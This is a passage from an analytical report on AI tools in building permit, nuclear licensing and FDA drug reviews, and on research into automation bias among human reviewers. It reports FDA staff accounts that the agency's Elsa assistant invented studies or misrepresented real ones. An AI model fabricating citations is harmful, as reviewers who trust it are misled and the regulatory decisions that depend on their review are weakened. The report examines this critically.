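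The small city of Titusville reported a lower figure, approximately 80% accuracy, from a pilot that covered 132 development projects with about 250 rules per engineering review. Chen (2026), in *Your City's AI Checked 250 Building Code Rules*, attributes the figure to the city's announcement that it was extending its contract, and notes that nobody evaluated the tool independently. The figure is self-reported and second-hand, so it deserves little weight.

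Chen nevertheless uses the 80% figure to estimate that errors cause $25,000 of rework per project. She takes the figure to mean that SwiftGov judges 50 of the 250 rules wrongly on each project, and assumes that a tenth of those errors become defects in the finished building. She acknowledges that the tenth is a guess. The 50 is also uncertain, because "accuracy" could mean the share of correct verdicts, the share of applicable rules that the software identified, or something else. If most of the errors were false fails, they would waste reviewers' time but put few defects into buildings.

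Hernando County used SwiftGov to clear a backlog of about 6,000 applications after the hurricanes of 2024, and Axios cites the county's report that review time fell from 30 days to under two hours. Applications presumably spent much of the 30 days waiting in a queue, so the effort per review may have fallen much less sharply. The drop in review time also doesn't show how many violations the reviewers or the software missed.

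The Florida League of Cities advises officials to ask vendors for accuracy figures and to ask how they handle false positives. It doesn't mention the miss rate, which officials should also request.

### What inspectors found under SolarAPP+

All the accuracy figures above come from vendors or from comparing a checker with plan reviewers. Inspections provide another source of evidence because inspectors see the finished work. Rooftop solar is the best source of this evidence, since SolarAPP+ issues permits without a plan reviewer and an inspector then visits the installation.

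In its review of 2021 data, NREL found that SolarAPP+ projects from seven local governments failed about 17% of inspections, compared with 27% for traditional projects. But it concluded that overall failure rates were "not significantly different", so chance could explain the gap. The following year's results were somewhat stronger. NREL reported in its *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2022 Data)* that SolarAPP+ projects failed inspections about 28% less often, and concluded that the program "may improve" inspection outcomes.

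There is no sign that replacing the plan reviewer with fixed rules led to more failed inspections. This evidence about automatic approval is reassuring, and it comes from real permits. NREL estimates that SolarAPP+ saved about 9,900 staff hours in 2022 and that a typical project finished its inspection 13 business days sooner than one with traditional permitting. For 2023, NREL's *Automated Permitting With SolarAPP+ Grew in 2023* puts the difference at around 14.5 business days.

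The lower failure rate doesn't prove that the program checks plans better than people do. Installers who choose SolarAPP+ may be more experienced, or may use it for simpler roofs. They also receive a checklist for the inspection, which could help them do better work whatever the quality of the plan check. NREL, which evaluated the program, also led its development.

An installation can also fail inspection because of poor workmanship, such as loose wiring, or because it doesn't match the approved design. The real failure rates were 27% under manual review and 17% under SolarAPP+, but suppose they had the following hypothetical breakdown. Under manual review, 25 of every 100 installations fail because of workmanship and two because of design errors. Under SolarAPP+, 13 fail because of workmanship and four because of design errors. The failure rate would then fall by ten percentage points even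 though twice as many design errors had got past the plan check.

Some design errors may not appear in the results. NREL describes the checklist as a way to verify workmanship and "adherence to the approved design". If the program approved a design that broke the code, an inspector who only compared the roof with that design would miss the error.

Cities could collect more precise evidence by recording the code section behind each failed inspection. An official could then look up whether the checker had tested the plans against that rule and passed them. If an inspector finds a staircase too steep in a house built exactly to its approved plans, both the checker and the reviewer missed the violation, and Seattle's trial counted any such case as agreement between them.

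## What can AI check in nuclear and drug applications?

A reviewer can settle many questions in a house permit application by measuring, but in a reactor or drug application, comparing a number with a limit is often the easy last step of a long technical argument. For example, US regulations cap the temperature of a reactor's fuel cladding (the metal tubes that hold the fuel) at 2,200°F in an accident that drains the coolant. If an applicant reports a peak of 2,050°F, any checker can confirm that this is below the limit. But the 2,050°F comes from a computer simulation, so the reviewer has to decide whether the simulated accident is severe enough and whether the emergency pumps would start as fast as the applicant assumes.

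Drug reviewers face the same difficulty. If a fifth of the patients in a trial dropped out, software can confirm that the application accounts for all of them and that the totals agree. But to judge whether the drug works, a reviewer also has to consider why they left. If most of them left because they weren't improving, an analysis of the remaining patients will make the drug look better than it is.

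The table gives invented examples of four questions a reviewer might ask.

| Question | Reactor example | Drug example | Can a test mark the answer right or wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a required item present? | An analysis of a pipe break | A report for every trial | Yes |
| Do the documents agree? | The same coolant temperature in two chapters | The same number of deaths in the summary and the data | Yes |
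| Has the agency accepted something similar? | An earlier application that used the same simulation | An earlier drug with the same measure of success | Partly, because similarity is a matter of degree |
| Is the argument sound? | The simulation covers the worst realistic accident | The benefit isn't an effect of the dropouts | Only if experts agree on the answer |

An LLM can attempt all four, but its answers to the last are the hardest to test. Later events are also less useful for judging the quality of a review. Inspectors provided an outside check on SolarAPP+ by visiting thousands of roofs, but serious reactor accidents are far too rare to show which method of review works better.

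### How SimplifAI handles a power uprate

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, launched an internal chatbot called SimplifAI in August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Staff can choose whether to use it, and most of the agency's AI projects are still pilots. *NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) describes plans for 2026 to extend AI to acceptance reviews and to try out AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task on their own.

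NRC staff are trying SimplifAI on power uprates, which are requests to raise the output of an existing reactor. Such a review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 technical branches, according to Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*. The agency has a large archive of earlier uprate applications, questions and decisions for an LLM to search. Staff work with "companions", versions of SimplifAI that combine standing instructions, selected documents and ready-made prompts.

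When an application arrives, the project manager can use a companion to check whether it addresses the required elements. This is a completeness check, like those CivCheck ran on Seattle's intake files. The companion can also write a one-page summary of the plant's current licence, the proposed changes and the reasons for them.

The manager can then have the companion sort the application by how closely reviewers should examine each part. The LLM is prompted to put every numbered technical section into bin 1, 2 or 3, using the criteria in LIC-112, an NRC guidance document. It returns a table with an explanation for each choice and the criterion it applied. Nakanishi demonstrates this on a sample application.

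A separate AI companion helps the engineers who review the reactor and its containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material in. It compares the application with precedents and checks it against formal questions the NRC asked earlier applicants. It also finds the relevant parts of the plant's existing licence and supplies templates for the written evaluation. Staff are testing its prompts on current applications.

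LLMs are useful for searching old questions, because a new employee may not know what a retired colleague asked about a similar plant ten years ago. But the search can't find a question that nobody has asked. A precedent can also mislead reviewers. If the NRC once accepted a simulation for a plant whose pumps start in ten seconds, the same simulation may still be wrong for a plant whose pumps take 30 seconds, even if the two applications use almost identical wording.

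### Why the sorting step matters most

If the companion fails to flag a missing analysis at acceptance, the engineer who needs it will probably notice. If it suggests a poor precedent, she can reject the suggestion because she is already studying the section. A sorting mistake is harder to catch. When a section that needs close review is sorted into light review, the engineer may not study it long enough to discover the mistake.

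As with permit checkers, high overall accuracy can hide errors on the difficult areas. Suppose 12 of the 120 technical areas need close review, and the LLM's only mistake is to assign three of them to lighter review. Its accuracy is 97.5%, but a quarter of the difficult areas get too little attention.

The explanations in the table help because a manager can compare each one with the guidance, but they are also easy to skim. "No change to the approved method" is a sensible reason for a light review, but the manager has to open the application to confirm that the method is the same.

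The NRC could measure this kind of error using its records of past uprates, which identify the sections that led to serious questions. Staff could run the prompt on those applications and count how many of those sections it assigned to lighter review.

### How much time has AI saved?

Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said in June 2026 that AI was shortening licensing reviews. Graham (2026) puts the saving in months in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. A saving of that size is plausible, but the NRC has had other reasons to speed up. According to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), a May 2025 executive order required the agency to set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for decisions on the continued operation of existing ones.

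The agency was also finishing reviews ahead of schedule before it had SimplifAI. According to NRC figures, it reviewed a construction permit for Kairos Power's Hermes 1 test reactor in 18 months instead of the planned 21, and one for Hermes 2 in ten months instead of 14. It granted both permits before August 2025. TerraPower's permit for a plant in Wyoming, granted after the executive order, took 18 months instead of 27. AI may have contributed to that larger saving, but the deadline may have too.

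The NRC does not appear to have published an error rate for SimplifAI, and its stated goals concern speed more than accuracy. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that in September 2026, chief AI officer Caroline Carusone said she wanted to hear that inspectors spent less time on administration and technical reviewers found information faster. She added that the agency must achieve this without compromising the quality or independence of its decisions. To check this, the NRC would need to measure more than time saved. For example, it could compare the number of serious problems reviewers find with and without the tool.

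Projected savings are much larger. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) describes a project funded by the Department of Energy that analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications. The project found no "blocking issues" (presumably problems that would hold up approval) in 95% of the exchanges between the NRC and applicants, and it proposes that AI agents handle such routine exchanges. Dave estimates that a review would then take 15 months and cost $28 million, compared with seven years and $500 million for the company NuScale around 2020. The conclusion gives a 65% cut in time, but going from seven years to 15 months is an 82% cut, so the two estimates seem to have different starting points.

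The 95% figure is less helpful than it looks because it doesn't show whether an AI agent could recognize the other 5%. Reviewers often ask a question because they don't know whether there is a problem, so a satisfactory answer doesn't mean the question was unnecessary.

### Everstar's 208 pages

Applicants are using AI too. In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced a test in which Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, converted a safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of material for an NRC licence application. Gordian generated the document in one day, while a team normally needs four to six weeks.

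Experts had already written the safety analysis and two related documents that Gordian used as sources. They also wrote "skill modules", detailed instructions for each step of the drafting. The modules required Gordian to cite a source for its statements, listed what each section had to contain and included routines for Gordian to check its own work. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), Gordian could also search the NRC's document archive and federal regulations.

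A subject-matter expert who reviewed the result called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. Producing a decent first draft in a day is a real achievement, but the Department of Energy promises more in its announcement: output that is "computed and verified, not inferred".

The draft was incomplete, which a department spokesperson described as "a direct reflection of the inputs, not a failure of the tool". That defence is fair because the source analysis was preliminary, and leaving a gap is better than inventing a number. Gordian also flagged missing and inconsistent information in the sources, which would help any applicant.

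Nuclear News reports that Gordian also needed improvement in telling a safety limit from an operating range. This is the more serious weakness. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs between 480 and 500°C and must never exceed 600°C. A draft that gives 600°C as the top of the normal range would let operators run the plant with no safety margin. Because the number and the cited document are both real, a reviewer who only confirmed that each citation exists would miss the mistake.

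The one-day figure covers generating the document. An expert who spent 15 minutes on each page would need another 52 hours to check it, and someone also has to write the skill modules and correct the errors. Even so, the total could be well below a team's four to six weeks. The department has not said how many errors the expert found, but it is developing a scoring method for Gordian. Idaho National Laboratory's *AI For Permitting*, in the same NRC workshop slides as Lacich, recommends measuring the error rates of such tools.

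This kind of conversion may soon become common. In October 2026, the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactors reuse analyses and test data from Energy and Defense Department projects. The agency says it will still review each application independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

### When AI both writes and checks

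The same companies and laboratories are building tools to write applications and to review them. Lacich, who works for Microsoft, presents one product that both drafts permit documents from earlier ones and compares an application with the regulations before the applicant files it. The Department of Energy plans a "reviewing agent" to judge Gordian's drafts against NRC guidance. Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the company Atomic Canyon want AI to "automate aspects of the review process", according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025). One AI tool could therefore draft an application, another check it before filing, and a third flag the parts that the NRC's engineers should read closely.

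An AI checker may make the same mistakes as the AI tool that drafted the submission. Suppose a draft contains 20 errors and the checker normally misses 10% of errors, so it should leave two. If both tools use the same model, they may share the misunderstanding behind ten of the errors. The checker would then miss all ten, plus one of the other ten, leaving 11. Both tools could quite possibly use the same model in nuclear licensing. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes a Microsoft licensing proposal that used an OpenAI model, and SimplifAI also runs on an OpenAI model. Using a different model for the checker would help, but not if both tools rely on the same faulty source document.

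AI drafting also makes comparison with precedents less informative. When engineers wrote every application themselves, close agreement with an approved one suggested that they had followed an accepted method. A tool that drafts from the NRC's archive will produce text that resembles approved applications whether or not the underlying analysis is sound.

Applicants can also revise a draft until the pre-check finds nothing wrong. The agency wants them to do this when the problem is a missing signature, but if the problem is a technical argument, they may only have found wording that passes the check. Reviewers who used muddled writing as a sign of muddled analysis also lose that clue, because LLMs write fluently about almost anything.

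AI checks are still useful for finding inconsistencies, such as two different coolant temperatures in a 5,000-page application, whoever wrote it. But a report of no errors deserves less confidence when AI wrote the application than when engineers did, unless someone has tested the checker on the kinds of mistakes the drafting tool makes.

### Guerra and Khlaaf's objection

Sofia Guerra is a nuclear safety specialist, and Heidy Khlaaf is the head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Both support nuclear energy. "It's safe because we make it safe", Guerra said in remarks quoted by the AI Now Institute. She counts the time people spend on licensing as part of making it safe.

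In the United Kingdom, a reactor operator must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the plant is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. To write one, engineers look for hazards, work out what could go wrong and compare ways of preventing it, and they may change the design as a result. Guerra and Khlaaf conclude that the purpose of the document is to ensure that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them. If an LLM writes the safety case, the operator can submit it without understanding those risks.

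Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that a later human review would solve the problem. An LLM can write convincing text with subtle errors and omissions, and automation bias makes these harder for even experts to notice. They cite a 2025 NASA review in which Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman found no studies of how automating safety arguments affects the people who supervise the work. Graydon and Lehman warn that the change in a person's role "might set the human up to fail".

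The agencies reply that experts remain in charge. The Department of Energy describes its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Nicholas Buggs, the NRC's chief enterprise architect, said "We're always validating, always looking at the outputs", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. Carusone says the NRC is teaching staff how to validate and challenge the tools' output.

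Some of Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence is weak. They cite a 2024 test in which leading models correctly answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions, but those models are old and had no documents to consult, whereas Gordian drafts from sources. They also predict that reviewing AI text properly would take longer than writing without AI, partly because a 2025 study found that experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools. The Everstar test suggests their prediction may be too pessimistic for licence documents, although nobody has published how long it took to turn the draft into a correct final version.

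Their argument about understanding is stronger because it would apply even to an LLM that never made mistakes. How much it matters depends on the task. In the Everstar test, experts had already analysed the hazards and the tool converted their work to another format, which required little understanding except in cases such as the confusion over safety limits. If an LLM instead chose which accidents to analyse, the engineers would skip the thinking that the licence is supposed to demonstrate. The same distinction applies to reviewers. An NRC engineer who uses SimplifAI to find an old question still has to judge the answer, but one who starts from a drafted evaluation reads a conclusion before reaching her own.

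The agencies' reply is also vague about what "validate" means. An expert might trace every number to its source and redo the important calculations, or only read the draft and correct whatever looks odd. The more thorough check takes highly experienced staff many hours, and the NRC is losing such staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. He said many of those who left were senior experts and that "interns and fellows" would replace them.

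New staff normally gain experience by doing the reading and comparing that SimplifAI now does for them. Guerra told 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* that she worries about people losing the know-how to act when something goes wrong. The NRC hopes the tool will instead pass decades of institutional knowledge on to newcomers. Both could happen, since a newcomer may find the right precedent sooner but be worse at recognizing when it doesn't apply.

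### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, launched an internal AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) lists Elsa's original tasks. The table pairs each of four tasks from that list with a hypothetical error that a reviewer could easily overlook.

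| Elsa's task | An error that would be hard to see |
|---|---|
| Summarize reports of side effects | The summary omits a rare but fatal reaction |
| Compare drug labels | The comparison misses a changed dose warning |
| Help review the plan for a clinical trial | The plan measures a blood marker that doesn't predict recovery, and Elsa raises no concern |
| Identify priorities for inspection | A badly run factory stays off the list |

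Most of these errors are omissions. A reviewer can look up a study that Elsa cites, but has to read the original reports to find a side effect missing from a summary. The inspection task has the same weakness as SimplifAI's sorting step, because a factory wrongly left off the list may not get the visit that would reveal the mistake.

In July 2025, CNN reported complaints from current and former FDA staff, three of whom said that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable", one source said. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said that he had not heard those specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. A Department of Health and Human Services spokesperson said CNN had taken the FDA's information out of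 context and relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version.

The employees' accounts are credible evidence that Elsa made such errors, because LLMs are known to invent citations and all three employees described the same problem. But the accounts don't show that an invented study ever influenced an approval, and they can't show how often the errors happened. Three bad answers would make the tool close to useless for research if it had given 30 in total, but would be a minor nuisance if it had given 30,000. In its reply, the department disputes the sources' motives and experience but gives no error rate for the version they should have used.

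The FDA has since replaced Elsa's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini, so complaints from mid-2025 are weak evidence of the current version's error rate. Elsa 4.0, released in May 2026, can create charts, analyse data, turn scanned pages into searchable text and run custom agents. The FDA also connected it to HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 data sources and systems. Reviewers previously had to gather documents and put them into Elsa themselves, but now they can ask it to search the agency's data directly.

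Direct access could reduce invented citations because Elsa can retrieve the real document, but it may also make omissions harder to notice. When reviewers picked out reports by hand, they knew which ones Elsa had used, but they may not know if it misses one when searching 40 systems. Athni warns that a retrieval error could now spread through later stages of a review, and that staff who rely on AI summaries may get worse at evaluating the evidence themselves.

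The FDA says that "human subject matter experts verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation", according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. The law firm still considers it unclear to what extent Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, may invent citations or misrepresent findings. Officials say AI does not make regulatory decisions at the agency today, but they would not rule it out for the future. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a House committee in April 2026 that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools. Such wide use makes the lack of an error rate more important.

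The FDA could quickly measure how often Elsa invents citations. Staff could look up a random sample of 300 citations from its answers. If all 300 studies existed, the agency could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of Elsa's citations were invented. Checking whether Elsa had described the studies correctly would take longer because someone would have to read them. To measure omissions, experts would need to list the important side effects in a set of old applications before seeing Elsa's summaries, then count how many the summaries left out.

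## Do reviewers look less closely once a tool has given a verdict?

The agencies that use AI to review permits, reactors and drugs give similar assurances that a person checks its results for errors. That helps only if the person still looks for problems after seeing what the tool reported. Psychologists have been testing whether people do this since the 1990s, mostly with pilots and doctors. In several experiments, people using a faulty tool missed problems they would probably have caught without it.

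Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots, describe automation bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people rely on the machine's result instead of looking for evidence themselves.

The bias leads to two kinds of error, which the invented Seattle house from earlier can illustrate. Suppose the checker misreads the 40-inch-high deck as 30 inches and wrongly passes the house on lot coverage. If the reviewer sees the green check and never opens the side view showing the deck's height, she makes an omission error, overlooking a problem because the tool didn't flag it. Omission errors let violations through. Now suppose the checker mistakes the roof outline for the walls and wrongly fails a compliant house. If the reviewer sends the applicant a correction notice without measuring anything, she makes a commission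 error by acting on a wrong result. Commission errors mostly cause applicants delay and expense.

### When is reliance excessive?

A reviewer who looks less closely isn't necessarily biased. If a tool reads ceiling heights correctly 999 times in 1,000, she would do better to spend her time on the fire exits than on measuring every ceiling again. She relies on the tool too much if its mistakes outweigh its help and she could have avoided that by checking more.

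To measure the harm from a tool's mistakes, researchers need to compare how people review the same material without the tool, with a correct result from it, and with a wrong one. Suppose reviewers working alone miss 30% of one type of violation, and reviewers who have seen a false pass miss 60%. The false pass accounts for 30 percentage points. The 60% figure alone wouldn't show this, because the violation might be hard to spot even without the tool. Researchers also have to weigh that harm against the violations the tool helps people find.

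A log of how long reviewers spend on each drawing is easier to collect, but it can show only that they look less, not whether they miss more as a result.

### The cockpit experiments

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared people with and without an aid on the same events. Eighty students did a computer task modelled on flying. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button each time their plane passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

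The aid gave correct guidance on 88 of the 100 events, no prompt on six and a wrong instruction on six. The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly. The unaided figure in the third row follows from the others by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with correct guidance | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 |
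| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. They still did better overall, getting about 11 more events right when the aid was correct and about six fewer when it failed.

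Whether the aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. If the students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, its benefit would have disappeared once it failed on about a fifth of events, although they might have trusted a worse aid less. The score also weights all events equally, but one missed fire exit in a building plan can matter more than a dozen missing labels.

On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so their errors don't seem to come from a belief that it was perfect. Students who felt that the aid took over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

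In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The pairs did no better than the individuals.

Professional pilots made such errors too, in simulated flights that Mosier and colleagues ran. The pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A permit office should therefore be wary of asking reviewers afterwards whether they checked a plan, because they may sincerely remember a check they didn't make.

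### Prescriptions and scans

Doctors have used software that gives warnings or suggests diagnoses for decades. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from health care and other fields and found the same pattern as in the student experiment. In most of the research, decision aids improved overall performance, but people often failed to recognize the new errors that the aids can introduce.

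*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested all three conditions needed to measure the harm. The 120 participants prescribed drugs on a computer, with or without software that gave alerts about prescribing errors.

| | No software | Software correct | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission errors | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% (alert missing) |
| Commission errors | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% (false alert) |

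When the software failed to flag a problem, participants were about 29 percentage points more likely to overlook it than they would have been without the software. False alerts had a larger effect.

These results also make it possible to estimate how good a tool must be before it helps. If *c* is the share of problems that the tool flags, then the share that its users miss is:

missed problems = (*c* × 8.3%) + ((1 − *c*) × 77.8%)

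Users working alone miss 49% of problems. They would miss 22% with a tool that flags 80% of problems, and 60% with one that flags 25%. A tool that flags less than about 41% would make them miss more than they do alone. Seattle's trial left it unclear whether CivCheck caught just over a quarter of violations or about four fifths. If plan reviewers reacted to it as these participants did to their software, it could make their reviews much better or somewhat worse. The calculation assumes that people would trust a weak tool as much as a strong one, but reviewers who knew that a tool missed most violations would probably rely on it less.

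Experience reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
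|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares correct suggestions with wrong ones, so part of each drop may come from losing useful help. The drop would probably be smaller if wrong suggestions were compared with working alone.

People can also show automation bias when a tool makes them more accurate overall. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, affecting fewer than 2% of readings, to automation bias. Giving up the AI would have avoided those mistakes but increased the total number of errors.

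Doctors don't always accept a diagnosis made by software. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of cases in which software had wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat from electrical recordings of the heart. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases and presumably rejected it in the rest, but 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

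*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that the effect is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. This is the most worrying medical finding for permit offices, where the equivalent advice is a green check.

There is less evidence about LLMs. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when using an advanced LLM, even when the LLM was wrong. An LLM's fluent, confident explanations might worsen the bias more than a plain alert would. *Augmentation or erosion* describes this as plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

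### Mistakes that only the rules reveal

Pilots and radiologists do very different work from someone who compares a document with written rules. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment that is closer to permit review. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly from an AI, and asked them to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted several kinds of mistake.

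| Planted mistake | Share that participants caught |
|---|---|
| A garbled number, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| A number that doesn't meet the rules for what to report | 31% |

Participants missed more than two thirds of the mistakes in the last row, although each screen listed the rules at the bottom. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a distinction in emissions accounting, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

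Plan reviewers could face the same difficulty. If a checker reports a deck height of 80 inches and the drawing gives 30, the reviewer will probably notice. But suppose both give 30 inches above the finished ground. Seattle's rule measures from the ground level before construction, so if the builder has raised the ground by a foot, the deck is 42 inches high under the rule and counts toward lot coverage. The reviewer could confirm that the report matches the drawing and still miss the violation.

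The experiment is weaker evidence of automation bias than the prescribing study, because every participant saw suggested figures. Without an unaided group, nobody can tell how many mistakes participants missed because they trusted the AI and how many because the rules were confusing. The participants weren't specialists, and a trained reviewer should do better on the rules of her own city. The supposed AI was also unusually inaccurate, with errors in four of the seven figures that counted toward the results. A participant who rejected every figure would have scored 57%, not far below the actual average of about two thirds.

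### Judges who override the algorithm

Research on judges suggests otherwise. Many US courts give judges a score that estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on these scores, found that judges often override them.

The strongest study is a randomized field trial with a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw a tool's recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges who hadn't seen it. In a laboratory experiment, participants who received algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. Stevenson and Doleac found that the influence of such recommendations declined over time, whereas growing complacency would have increased it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that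 the evidence so far doesn't suggest judges rely too much on algorithms, though they call for longer studies.

A high override rate can reflect either careful review or random disagreement. A plan reviewer who rejected 30% of a checker's verdicts at random would still accept 70% of its false passes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm and others did worse. The better judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances, while the worse ones were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of how they will behave. A city that wants to know whether its reviewers use a checker well should therefore count how many of its wrong verdicts they catch.

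### Why people defer in some jobs and not in others

One likely reason is the kind of question the tool answers. A risk score is an uncertain prediction about a person's future. Studies of six tools used before trial put them between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges also have information that the tool lacks, and in sentencing they weigh aims such as punishment and deterrence, so they have good reasons to disagree with the score. A verdict on lot coverage, however, is a claim about a measurement, and a reviewer has little basis for disagreeing until she looks at the drawings.

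The effort of checking therefore matters. A judge has to consider the case whatever the score, so rejecting the recommendation takes little extra work. But a reviewer who doubts a green check may have to find the right sheet and measure the plan again, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

Beck and colleagues tested a small version of this by requiring half of their participants to enter the correct number whenever they rejected the AI's figure. The extra effort discouraged these participants from rejecting correct figures as well as wrong ones. They let more mistakes through, but their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% for the other participants.

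Findings on accountability are mixed. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, cites flight simulations in which people who were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. But Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable they made their pilots and found no significant effect. The pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, perhaps because careful people are more likely to feel accountable. BrainFacts also describes hiring research in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs didn't help. If reminders don't help, a policy that only declares the reviewer responsible may change little about how she works. Judges may feel responsible without a reminder because they decide in public and under their own names.

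People's experience of a tool's errors could also matter. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people lost trust in algorithms after seeing them fail, even when the algorithms were better than humans overall. In their own experiment, however, participants whose first three figures were all wrong did no better afterwards than those whose first three were all right. One reason may be that participants received no feedback on their answers, so many probably didn't realize that the early figures were wrong.

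Applicants complain to permit reviewers when the tool wrongly fails a submission, but rarely when it wrongly passes one. A reviewer could easily come to distrust the tool's fails and trust its passes, even if the passes are wrong more often.

### Plan reviewers and licensing staff

None of these experiments tested plan reviewers, nuclear licensing staff or drug licensing staff, and the NASA review mentioned earlier found no studies of people who supervise automated safety arguments. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation and health care, where people have long relied on automated tools. For this it cites Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who study public-sector decisions.

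Plan reviewers have some advantages over the people in these experiments. The students had about ten seconds to react to a gauge while steering, whereas reviewers can spend hours on an application and return to it the next day. Reviewers also know the code, unlike most of Beck and colleagues' participants. Several teams review the same plans, although the results from the paired students suggest that a second person doesn't always help.

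Other conditions in permit offices also make the bias more likely. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a tool's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. A short-staffed office with a good checker meets the first two conditions most of the day. An aid doesn't have to be nearly perfect for people to rely on it, since the one in the student experiment failed on 12% of events. By comparison, CivCheck disagreed with Seattle's reviewers on about 8% of checks.

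Reviewers who see a checker's report first will probably catch fewer of its false passes than they would have caught alone. The size of the effect is unknown, and the prescribing figures shouldn't be used to predict it. The effect should be smallest where the report shows a value and the sheet it came from, and largest where the reviewer would have to redo a long analysis to check the result.

Licensing work contains more of those long analyses. SimplifAI's sorting step is meant to make engineers look less closely at some sections of a reactor application. This becomes automation bias if the manager would have checked a colleague's reasons against the application but accepts the LLM's sorting without doing so. A sorting error is also more like the rule mistakes in the emissions experiment than like a garbled number, because everything on the page may be accurate and only someone who understands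 the method will see why the section needs more work.

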